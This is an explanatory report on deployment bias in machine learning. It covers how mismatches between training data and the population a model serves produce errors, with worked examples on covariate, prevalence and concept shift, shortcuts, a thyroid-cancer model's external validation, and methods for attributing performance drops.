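# Deployment bias in machine learning: when the people a model serves differ from its training data

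## What deployment bias is and where the idea came from

In machine learning, deployment bias is harm that arises when someone uses a model in a setting that doesn't match the data it was trained on or the use it was built for. For example, many researchers train image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of the photographs come from the United States, and most of the rest come from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. Only 1% come from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, cite a 2017 test by Shankar and colleagues in which an ImageNet classifier did significantly worse on certain objects and people, including bridegrooms, when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan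 or India. Most of the bridegrooms in its training data were photographed in other countries.

### Fitting, testing and using a model

A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case (the inputs) and returns a guess about something not yet known (the outcome). Developers collect past cases for which they know both the inputs and the outcome, and a fitting procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers until its guesses come close to the recorded outcomes.

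Suresh and Guttag describe a hypothetical loan-approval system. A team records the income, occupation, and debt history of 1,000 people, and whether each one repaid an earlier loan. The team fits several models to 600 of the records, compares them on another 100, and chooses one. It then reports the chosen model's score on the last 300, which it had kept aside until then. The team holds these records back because a flexible model can more or less memorise the 600, including their chance patterns, so its score on them would overstate how well it predicts for new people.

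The held-out score is an honest answer to a narrow question. All 1,000 records came from the same source, so the 300 show how the model does on new people *from that source*. Write $P$ for the distribution that produced the records, $Q$ for the distribution of people who apply after launch, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the size of an error. The team has measured

$$\frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \approx \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

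and the lender will live with $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x), y)]$. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, fine. If they differ, the 300 records alone put no limit on the gap. Three hundred thousand held-out records would pin down the first quantity more exactly and leave the second as unknown as before. The gap can open because the mix of applicants changes, because default becomes more or less common, or because the same facts about an applicant come to imply a different risk.

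The obvious remedy is external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from another place or time, ideally from the place where it will run. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, surveyed 313 articles, books, reports and news items on bias in AI. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), which summarizes that survey, describes a broad consensus that a decision-making system should be shown to be valid and reliable in the specific setting where its owners intend to use it.

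Three groups of people are involved in the loan example, and it is easy to run them together. The *training sample* is the people whose records the developers fitted the model to. The *target population* is the population they meant the sample to stand for: everyone in the state where the lender operates, perhaps, or everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. The *use population* is the people the lender in fact scores after launch. (Suresh and Guttag speak of a "development sample", which includes the held-out records as well.)

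A *population mismatch* is a difference between the training sample and the use population that matters for the predictions. In the loan example, there is one if the outcome is repayment. Only people who got a loan have a repayment record, so the training sample leaves out everyone lenders turned away. Some of those people will apply again, and the model will score them.

### How to read a model's score

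The same few measures appear in nearly every study of the subject. Suppose the loan model outputs a probability of default, and 60 of the 300 held-out borrowers defaulted. The lender picks a threshold and flags the 80 borrowers whose probability is above it. Of those 80, 45 defaulted.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real defaulters whom the model flags: 45 of 60, or 75%.
- *Specificity* is the share of people who repaid whom it leaves alone: 205 of 240, or about 85%.
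- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who really default: 45 of 80, or about 56%.

The lender will worry most about the 15 defaulters it missed, while applicants have more reason to worry about the 35 people it flagged who would have repaid.

All three numbers change if the lender moves the threshold. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among borrowers with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should default. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, halving every probability predicted by a calibrated model leaves the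 ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the model now gives everyone half their true risk. That is a serious fault for a lender who sets interest rates from the probabilities.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes three families of common definitions of fairness between groups. Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates, which is equivalent to equal sensitivity and specificity. Sufficiency requires equal predictive values. Whichever definition a developer picks, a check on held-out data, like any other held-out score, covers only people from the source of the data. Applying the result to a different social setting is one form of what fairness researchers call the portability trap.

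### From emergent bias to population bias

Concern about this kind of failure dates back to at least 1996, when Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, examined 17 systems and sorted the biases they found by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society, through institutions or the attitudes of the people who commission and design a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. Emergent bias appears only in use, after the design is finished, as knowledge, the population or values change. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Social Data*, call the 1996 paper the first attempt, to their knowledge, at a comprehensive account of bias in computer systems.

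Emergent bias can arise in two ways. The first is that society gains new knowledge that the system does not take in. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example is an expert system for treating AIDS patients that cannot incorporate new medical discoveries, so its advice becomes wrong for some patients as medicine advances. The second is a mismatch between the users and the design. Their hypothetical example is a cash machine that works as intended for customers who can read its written instructions, but that a bank installs in a neighbourhood where most residents cannot read.

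Neither example needs a model fitted to data. An expert system of that era typically held rules that specialists had written, and the cash machine displays text on a screen. But as in the loan example, the designers relied on assumptions about the world that did not hold where the system was used. In machine learning, a dataset takes the place of those assumptions. This should make the mismatch easier to measure, but it probably also makes it easier to overlook, because a team can download a dataset without asking whom it describes.

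Researchers who study society through social media ran into the same problem from the other side, as a problem about samples. Olteanu and colleagues define population biases as systematic distortions, in demographics or other characteristics, between the users in a dataset (or on a platform) and some target population. They describe three common forms:

- Different people join different platforms. Studies have found men and city dwellers over-represented on Twitter, and women on Pinterest.
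- Different people use the same platform differently. German Twitter users tended to use more hashtags, Korean users to reply more to each other, so a method that assumes one style of use will misread the other group.
- Researchers often cannot see the trait they care about and use a stand-in. Someone who wants the views of young graduates may settle for accounts that list a university, and such accounts may be an odd subset of graduates.

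Whether a sample is biased in this sense depends on what it is used to study. Tweets by adults who say they live in the UK may be a good sample for studying how British people behave on Twitter, but they are a skewed sample for studying what British adults think, and the size of the skew is often unknown. Collecting ten times as many tweets from the same users would not reduce it. Olteanu and colleagues treat change over time separately, as temporal biases, because both the people on a platform and their habits shift from year to year.

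Their definition compares a dataset with a target population, which is what matters to a researcher drawing conclusions about society. A deployed model adds another comparison, between the population its developers had in mind and the one it serves. A perfectly drawn sample of Boston has no population bias with respect to Boston, but it may be the wrong sample for a model used in Indianapolis.

### Two meanings of "deployment bias"

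The Boston and Indianapolis example comes from Suresh and Guttag, whose paper is also where the terminology becomes awkward. They wanted to replace the vague complaint that "data is biased" with something an engineer could act on, and they open with two imagined colleagues. One, a medical researcher, finds that a heart-attack model misses more cases in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and refits the model, and it improves. The other finds that a hiring model rates women as unsuitable and adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes. The hiring model's outcome variable was human ratings of candidates, which were prejudiced, so the added data carried the same prejudice.

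So they separate seven sources of harm by the stage at which each one enters.

| Source of harm | How it arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical bias | The data record the world accurately, and the world produces a harmful model | Word embeddings (numerical representations of words) link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few people of some kind, and the model does badly on them | ImageNet and photographs from Pakistan or India |
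| Measurement bias | A recorded variable is a poor proxy, or a worse proxy for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police patrol minority communities more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same inputs mean different things | General language tools take a local rapper's lyrics for threats |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | Shrinking a model preserves frequent patterns at the expense of rare ones |
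| Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not represent the use population | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias (narrow sense) | People use the model for something other than its intended problem | Courts use a score for future offending to help set the length of a sentence |

Suresh and Guttag place population mismatch mainly under representation bias, in the second row, though most people would expect to find it in the last. In one of their three routes to representation bias, developers define a target population that doesn't reflect the use population, as when they take data from Boston and apply the model in Indianapolis. The same problem arises when they use 30-year-old data from Boston for a model that will serve Boston today. In another route, developers sample unevenly from a sensible target population. For example,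 a model of an infectious disease might be meant for all adults, while medical data exist only for people who were thought ill enough to screen.

In the remaining route, the training data matches the population the model serves, but some group makes up only a small part of both. For example, a medical dataset might represent adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even a perfect sample would contain little data on pregnancy, so a model serving exactly that population would probably do worse on pregnant patients. If it erred on 30% of them and 5% of everyone else (invented figures), its overall error rate would be 6.25%, which looks respectable. The same model would err on 30% of patients at an antenatal clinic.

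Suresh and Guttag reserve the term "deployment bias" for a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people actually use it. This often happens because developers build and test a model as if it acted alone, when in practice a judge or a doctor reads the output and then decides. In their notation the final decision is $d = h(f(x), z)$, where $f(x)$ is the prediction, $z$ is other information about the situation, and $h$ is the person or institution that acts on both. Deployment bias in this narrow sense is a problem in $h$, whereas representation bias is a problem in the choice of target population or in the sampling function $s$ that draws people from it. Suresh and Guttag allow that the categories can overlap, but the distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. Better sampling, for example, won't stop a judge from using a score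 for the wrong purpose.

In the narrow sense, then, a Boston model that doctors in Indianapolis use for its intended purpose has representation bias but no deployment bias. This definition is defensible, but the term sounds broader, and other writers have not kept to it. Baumann, citing Suresh and Guttag among others, writes that deployment adds bias when people use systems in environments "different from those for which they were trained", which is close to the broad sense.

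NIST's publications do not settle which sense of the term is right. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, use the narrow sense, in which deployment bias arises when a system serves as a decision aid, because the person using it may act on its predictions in ways that nobody modelled. Their diagram of biases lists it next to groupthink, funding bias and the sunk cost fallacy, none of which concerns who is in a dataset. They define population bias separately, in almost the same words as Olteanu and colleagues.

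Their entry for emergent bias is the closest to the broad sense of deployment bias: "Use of a system outside the planned domain of application". It adds that this commonly causes gaps between laboratory and real-world performance. Their entry for concept drift has the same text. Elsewhere, concept drift usually means a change over time in how inputs relate to the outcome, which is more specific, so readers who see either term in a NIST-derived document should check which meaning the writer intended.

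A later, larger NIST glossary has a different aim. In *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) say they want to show the range of meanings in use rather than declare one correct. Their list has 511 terms, 218 of them with at least two definitions. NIST offers the list on its *Glossary* page as a beta spreadsheet and promises a final release later. At least one version of the spreadsheet has an entry for "deployment" but none for "deployment bias".

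"Deployment bias" has no official definition, so this report uses the broad sense, which is more useful because the failures it covers all come from relying on evidence from one setting in another. In this sense, the term means harm from a mismatch between a model's training data or intended purpose and the setting where people use it. The narrow sense is always labeled "narrow". The broad sense covers using the Boston model in Indianapolis, using it 30 years later, and using a risk score made for another purpose in court sentencing. It also covers mismatches that the model causes by changing how people behave, which fairness researchers call the ripple effect trap.

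A mismatch between a model's training data and the people it serves is deployment bias only if it causes harm. A model trained in Boston might cause no harm in Indianapolis, either because the two cities are alike in every respect that matters to the prediction or because doctors in Indianapolis ignore its output. The harm can be allocative, meaning that someone loses a loan, a job or a treatment, or representational, meaning that a system demeans or stereotypes a group. Most of the evidence concerns allocative harm, which is easier to count.

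## How a population mismatch turns into errors

In the loan example, the team measured $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$ and the lender had to live with $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$. If $p(x,y)$ and $q(x,y)$ are the probabilities of each combination of inputs and outcome under $P$ and $Q$, these are

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

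Only the probabilities differ between the two sums. To see how they differ, factor the joint distribution, which we can do in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the mix of cases and $p(y\mid x)$ is the chance of each outcome for a case with given inputs. In the other factorization, $p(y)$ is how common each outcome is and $p(x\mid y)$ is what cases with that outcome look like. The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes:

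- *Covariate shift*: $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but $q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$. A lender gets more young applicants, but a young applicant with a given income and debt is as likely to default as before.
- *Prevalence shift* (or label shift): $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but $q(x\mid y) = p(x\mid y)$. A clinic sees more flu in January than in October, but flu patients have the same symptoms.
- *Concept shift*: $q(y\mid x) \neq p(y\mid x)$. Applicants look the same on paper, but a recession has started and more of them default.

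These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, a prevalence shift multiplies everyone's odds of the outcome by the same factor:

$$\frac{q(1\mid x)}{q(0\mid x)} = \frac{p(1\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)} \times \frac{q(1)/q(0)}{p(1)/p(0)}.$$

So a prevalence shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, though in a very orderly way. Anyone who uses only the first factorization will count some or all of that change as concept shift. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) write in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost all real shifts mix the three forms in unknown proportions. The pure cases are still worth knowing because they cause different kinds of errors.

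| Shift | Ranking (AUC) | Calibration | Repair in principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate | Can rise or fall | Holds if the model is right for every kind of case | Reweight the old records, or collect data on the unfamiliar cases |
| Prevalence | Holds | Fails by a predictable amount | Multiply all predicted odds by one factor |
| Concept | Can fail | Fails | Collect outcomes from the use population, or add the missing variables |

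### When the mix of people changes

Suppose a model errs on 5% of group A and 25% of group B. In a training sample that is 90% A and 10% B, its average error is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 7\%$. If the population it serves is 40% A and 60% B, its average error is $0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 17\%$. The average rises only because the mix of groups changes, while the model and its error rate on each group stay the same.

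In general, if group B makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the average error is $(1-\pi)R_A + \pi R_B$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the error rates on the two groups. Raising that share by $\Delta\pi$ adds $\Delta\pi\,(R_B - R_A)$ to the average error, here 10 points (half of 20). If the model erred equally often on both groups, changing the mix wouldn't change the average error.

The same arithmetic works if we treat every value of $x$ as its own small group. Let $R(x)$ be the model's average loss on cases with inputs $x$. Under covariate shift $R(x)$ stays put, and

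$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \sum_x \big(q(x) - p(x)\big)\,R(x).$$

Under covariate shift, average loss rises only if the new population has more of the cases on which the model's loss $R(x)$ was already high. Part of that loss is unavoidable because the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. A lender that moves into a market full of borderline applicants will make more mistakes even with the best possible model. A better model could remove the rest of the loss, so covariate shift does avoidable damage only where the model's predictions are worse than the best possible ones.

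Models tend to be wrong where the training data were thin, because a handful of records, or pure extrapolation, determined the fit. They also tend to be wrong where their form is too simple. A straight line fitted to a curve will follow the curve where most of the data lie and miss it elsewhere, and a covariate shift can put more people where the line fits badly. This second problem goes away if the model's form can express the true relation. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting then has the best worst-case performance under covariate shift.

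*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that calibration and ranking respond differently to a change in population. Calibration concerns the outcome given the inputs, which covariate shift doesn't change, so a model stays calibrated if its predictions are right for each kind of patient. Being right on average among patients with the same prediction isn't enough. For example, suppose a model ignores sex and predicts 20% for men whose true risk is 10% and for women whose true risk is 30%. It is calibrated in a sample with equal numbers of each, but in a women's clinic it underestimates risk by 10 percentage points.

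The AUC can change from one population to another even when every predicted probability is correct. Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, and the model assigns each patient the correct risk. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.90. At a general practice where nine patients in ten are in the low-risk group, the same correct probabilities give an AUC of about 0.74, because half of the people who fall ill now come from the low-risk group, and the model gives them the same risk as the people in that group who stay well. Someone who saw only the two AUCs might wrongly conclude that the model's probabilities were no longer correct.

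### When the outcome becomes rarer or more common

A test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Give it to 1,000 people in a hospital where 20% have the disease. Of the 200 who are ill, it flags 160. Of the 800 who are well, it flags 80. So 160 of the 240 people it flags are ill, a positive predictive value of 67%. Now use the test to screen 1,000 people of whom 2% have the disease. It flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are well, and 16 out of 114 is 14%. In symbols, with prevalence $\pi$,

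$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sens} \cdot \pi}{\text{sens} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - \pi)}.$$

A doctor who learned in the hospital that a positive result means "probably ill" would be wrong for about six out of seven positive results in the screening programme.

Sensitivity depends only on people who are ill, and specificity only on people who are well, so changing the ratio of the two groups doesn't affect either measure or the AUC. It does affect calibration, and the model's predicted 67% after a positive result is now almost five times too high. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can easily correct this. The odds of disease before testing fell from 1/4 to 1/49, so multiplying all the predicted odds by 4/49 gives the right probabilities, and the 67% becomes 14%.

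*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammatory illness of childhood. It attributes the model's miscalibration to a difference in incidence, which was 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. The researchers updated the model by changing only its intercept. In a logistic model, this multiplies all the predicted odds by the same constant.

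Expecting a test's sensitivity to carry over from one place to another assumes that ill people look alike in both. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives an example where they wouldn't. Two areas have different policies on who is referred for an ultrasound, so patients are scanned at different stages of the disease. If one area's patients are at an earlier stage, the test will probably miss more of them and so have lower sensitivity there.

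Van Amsterdam offers a rule of thumb for which pattern to expect. A diagnosis usually runs from effects (symptoms) back to a cause (the disease), and if the disease is more common in one clinic than another, the result is a prevalence shift. A prognosis usually runs from causes (age, cholesterol) to a later effect, and if the clinics see different patients, the result is a covariate shift. So diagnostic models should keep their AUC and lose calibration when used in a new clinic, and prognostic models should do the reverse. In a registry of cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that the AUC of prognostic models did vary more in external validation. But only 16 of the 1,170 validations tested diagnostic models, so this is weak support. The rule also doesn't cover cases where a third factor drives both the inputs and the outcome.

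### When the same inputs come to mean something else

Concept shift is the hardest of the three to deal with, because the old records contain no evidence of the new relation between inputs and outcomes. It can leave the ranking of applicants unchanged, as when every applicant's odds of default double, or it can reverse the ranking.

Sometimes the way data are recorded changes even though the people don't. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes an investigation by Ankerst and colleagues of models that predict prostate biopsy results, in which the weight on family history varied between settings. Researchers follow a protocol and record almost any relative with prostate cancer, including a second-degree relative who had a harmless tumour in old age. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to note a family history only if it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a young father. A "yes"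 in the clinic's records therefore indicates more risk than a "yes" in the research data, and a model fitted to one will give inaccurate risk estimates when applied to the other.

More often, the cause is an unrecorded variable. Suppose employment depends on education, and one state has more graduates than another. This difference is a covariate shift if education is among the model's inputs. If it isn't, two people with identical inputs have different chances of being employed depending on their state, which is a concept shift.

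Reddy and colleagues generalize this. If an unrecorded factor influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in how common that factor is can produce covariate, prevalence and concept shift all at once. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input in every environment, but a regression fitted to the pooled environments predicts that it falls, an example of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to generalize to new environments produced similar errors. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about the hidden factor improved the predictions.

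### Shortcuts

A fitting procedure will exploit anything that lowers the training loss. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a small marker on the image. If 80% of the pneumonia patients have the marker and 10% of the others do, the marker multiplies the odds of pneumonia by eight. A model that uses it will beat one that uses only the lungs. The held-out images come from the same hospital, so the held-out score will favour it as well. Then a second hospital buys the model and uses portable machines for everyone. A patient whose lungs alone suggest a 10% risk now gets a prediction of 47%. (The figures are invented, and assume that the marker and the look of the lungs are independent among patients with the same diagnosis.)

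Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a cue like this, which predicts the outcome at the training site for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. In the terms above, this is a concept shift, because the relation between the model's full set of inputs and pneumonia changes between sites, even though the relation between lungs and pneumonia stays the same.

Some of the most worrying shortcuts involve group membership. Jones and Glocker divide a medical image into $x_Z$, the features that the disease causes, and $x_A$, the features that reveal a patient's sex, race or age. They call a dataset unbiased if $x_A$ adds nothing once you know $x_Z$:

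$$p(y \mid x_Z, x_A) = p(y \mid x_Z).$$

A diagnostic model can fail on a population that differs from its training data because the disease presents differently across groups, is more common in one group, or is labeled less accurately in one group. A model that matched the inaccurate labels perfectly would still reproduce their bias.

A model can exploit a patient's group membership only if it can be inferred from the image, and how accurately it can be inferred varies a lot between images. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict the patient's group in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC for predicting sex was at least 0.98 on chest X-rays but only 0.64 on photographs of the retina. The AUC for predicting race from chest X-rays was about 0.94 to 0.95.

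They then deliberately mislabeled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy in the training data, and tested the resulting disease models on clean labels. Where the group AUC was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The few wrong labels were outweighed by the many correct ones, and the affected group benefited from what the model learned about everyone else. The harm to the group grew as it became easier to recognize, because the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for those patients. The corruption was artificial, but the result suggests that equally biased labels can be nearly harmless in one kind of image and harmful in another.

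Evidence on tabular data suggests that removing every cue without a causal link to the outcome can make predictions worse. Reddy and colleagues discuss a benchmark by Nastl and Hardt in which, on 16 datasets, models that used every available variable did better than models restricted to causal ones, both on familiar data and after a shift. They attribute this to the extra variables partly standing in for hidden factors. Jones and Glocker prove a related result for methods that erase group information from a model's internal representation. If the use population has the same distribution as the training data, erasing information that the model would otherwise have used must lose something relevant to the prediction. Erasing a cue makes sense if developers expect it to stop working where the model will be used, but they can't determine that from the training data.

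### A thyroid-cancer model whose ranking survived

Doctors often treat thyroid cancer with radioactive iodine, which tumours absorb, but some don't absorb it and others stop responding to it. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict this before the first dose. They fitted it to 212 patients at a hospital in Nanjing, held back another 90, and then tested it on 122 patients at a hospital in Zhenjiang.

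| | Nanjing (held-out) | Zhenjiang (external) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients (with the outcome) | 90 (14) | 122 (18) |
| AUC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed rate | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 40% |

The AUC hardly changed, so the model ranked patients about as well in Zhenjiang as in Nanjing. Its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated in both cities. A calibration slope of 1 means that predictions are spread out by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The slope was 0.366 in Nanjing and 0.304 in Zhenjiang, so most of this problem existed before the model was used in Zhenjiang. The average error did change direction, with the model predicting less than half the true rate in Nanjing and about 1.6 times the true rate in Zhenjiang.

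Tan and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen in training. In Nanjing, 9 of the 11 patients above it had the outcome, compared with 14 of 35 in Zhenjiang. The external AUC does not show this difference, which matters to anyone using the model to make decisions.

The outcome was about equally common in both places, so a prevalence shift can't be the explanation. The mix of patients is a better candidate. A mutation in the promoter of the TERT gene, the second most influential input, was present in 2.2% of the held-out Nanjing patients, 7.5% of the training patients and 23.8% of the Zhenjiang patients. Van Amsterdam's rule is that a prognostic model should keep its calibration when applied to new patients, but this one was never well calibrated, so the rule can't be relied on here. Shorter follow-up may also have contributed. The outcome counted if it occurred at any time during follow-up,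 and median follow-up was 16 months in Zhenjiang compared with 33 months or more in Nanjing, so the Zhenjiang doctors had less time to observe it.

All of these numbers are rough because there were so few events. The 95% interval for the external AUC is 0.83 to 0.96, so we can conclude only that the model's ranking did not get drastically worse.

### Splitting a drop in performance into its causes

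With the thyroid model, one can only guess how much each difference contributed. Several groups have tried to do better. Write $R_P(x)$ for the model's average loss on cases with inputs $x$ under the old relation between inputs and outcome, and $R_Q(x)$ for the same thing under the new one. The standard split changes one factor at a time:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_P(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P(x)]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(x) - R_P(x)]}_{\text{concept shift}}.$$

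$R_P(x)$ is undefined for people who never occur in the old population. If the training data contain nobody over 25, we cannot say how the old relation would apply to a 60-year-old.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this by comparing the two relations only on the kinds of people that both populations contain. They define a shared distribution $s(x) \propto p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is large only where both $p$ and $q$ are large. The drop then has three parts:

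- $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]$ is the loss from meeting more of the cases that were familiar but hard. Reweighting the training data may fix it.
- $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]$ is the loss from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. It calls for new labelled data or new variables.
- $\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$ is the loss on cases that were rare or absent in training. It calls for data on those cases in particular.

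To estimate how much weight each person should get, researchers can train a second classifier to guess which population the person comes from, then give more weight to people it can't confidently assign to either one.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 2018 US census data, using a model that predicts whether someone has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but only 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and as expected, the method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. When they added education and retrained the model, still on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

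In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed the errors to unfamiliar cases, and a model fitted to people of all ages reached 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The results are encouraging, but the researchers had created each shift themselves and knew what the method should find.

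Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to shifts that they had not built. They used five datasets of census and traffic records, 22 fitting methods and more than 86,000 model configurations. These are the seven cases they illustrate:

| Data and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
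| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

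One study examined 169 pairs of places or times between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In most pairs, the main cause was a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome (the paper gives the share as 80% in its introduction and 87.2% later). The researchers suspect that missing variables are responsible. They argue that images should be less affected because the pixels usually contain most of the information needed to identify the object.

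They also trained models on the largest demographic group in datasets that fairness researchers often use, then tested them on the smallest. A model fitted to white men did nearly as well on non-white women as the same type of model fitted to non-white women. So in those datasets, at least, the relation between inputs and outcomes mostly holds across groups, and moving to another state or city seems to be the bigger problem.

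TableShift seems to contradict this, but I think the two results conflict less than they appear to. Gardner and colleagues tested 19 methods on 15 tasks and found that the drop in accuracy correlated with the change in how common the outcome was, at about 0.7. They found no clear relation to covariate or concept shift. But they measure any change in $p(y)$, whatever caused it, and most changes in the relation between inputs and outcome also change how common the outcome is. A pure prevalence shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, as the formula for the odds shows, so Cai's method would count some of it as a changed relation. Both teams picked cases in which accuracy had clearly fallen, so neither result shows how often models fail when they are moved to a new population.

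A larger test by the same team supports the finding of Liu and colleagues. In the August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compare 45 methods across eight datasets and 172 source-target pairs. Changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes were still the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

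An average drop in accuracy can hide a much larger drop in a subgroup. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore test whether any sizeable subgroup suffers a large drop, then look for the variables that explain it. They took a model trained at an academic hospital to predict unplanned returns to hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing about two-fifths of the patients. The test pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After the team corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant subgroup loss from covariate shift, so part of the apparent difference between patients had come from how the data were prepared.

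They also revisited the move from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining the model for everyone raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 but made predictions worse for some people. Updating it only for the subgroup and variables that the test had flagged gave an AUC of 0.75. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gain over ordinary retraining may be due to chance.

Lenders have begun to use the same logic. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) sets out a procedure for credit scores that have become worse at separating defaulters from other borrowers. It checks for a change in the composition of the portfolio, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining deterioration to concept shift. That last step is somewhat suspect, since anything the earlier checks missed, including a bug in the data, will also be labeled concept shift.

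### When fairness appears to improve accuracy

Population mismatch can also mislead people comparing models. Developers often find that making a model fairer between groups reduces its accuracy, but occasionally it seems to increase it. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show that the increase can be an artefact of this mismatch. Their example is a health model trained on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of patients, but used in a region where the group makes up 30%.

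In an invented example, 10% of the patients in a training sample from medical centres belong to a minority group. An ordinary model fitted to this sample errs on 5% of the majority and 25% of the minority, while a model with a fairness constraint errs on 9% and 14%. On held-out data from the medical centres, the ordinary model's average error is 7% and the constrained model's is 9.5%, so the constraint appears to reduce accuracy. In the region, where the minority makes up 30% of the population, the averages are 11% and 10.5%, so the constraint appears to improve accuracy slightly.

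But the ordinary model was fitted with the minority at a third of its proper weight. If a model refitted with the right weights errs on 7% of the majority and 15% of the minority, its average error in the region is 9.4%. Compared with that model, the constraint raises the average error by 1.1 points. The constraint had seemed to help only because pushing the groups together also happened to give the minority more weight.

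Asiaee and Aryan express this as an identity. The fair model's error minus the ordinary model's error equals the error that fairness truly adds, plus the fair model's estimation error, minus the ordinary model's excess error over the best model for the use population. If that excess is large enough, the fair model has lower error than the ordinary one. They recommend correcting the group proportions before measuring how much error fairness adds. Their experiments on synthetic data and two standard datasets, Adult and COMPAS, agree with the theory.

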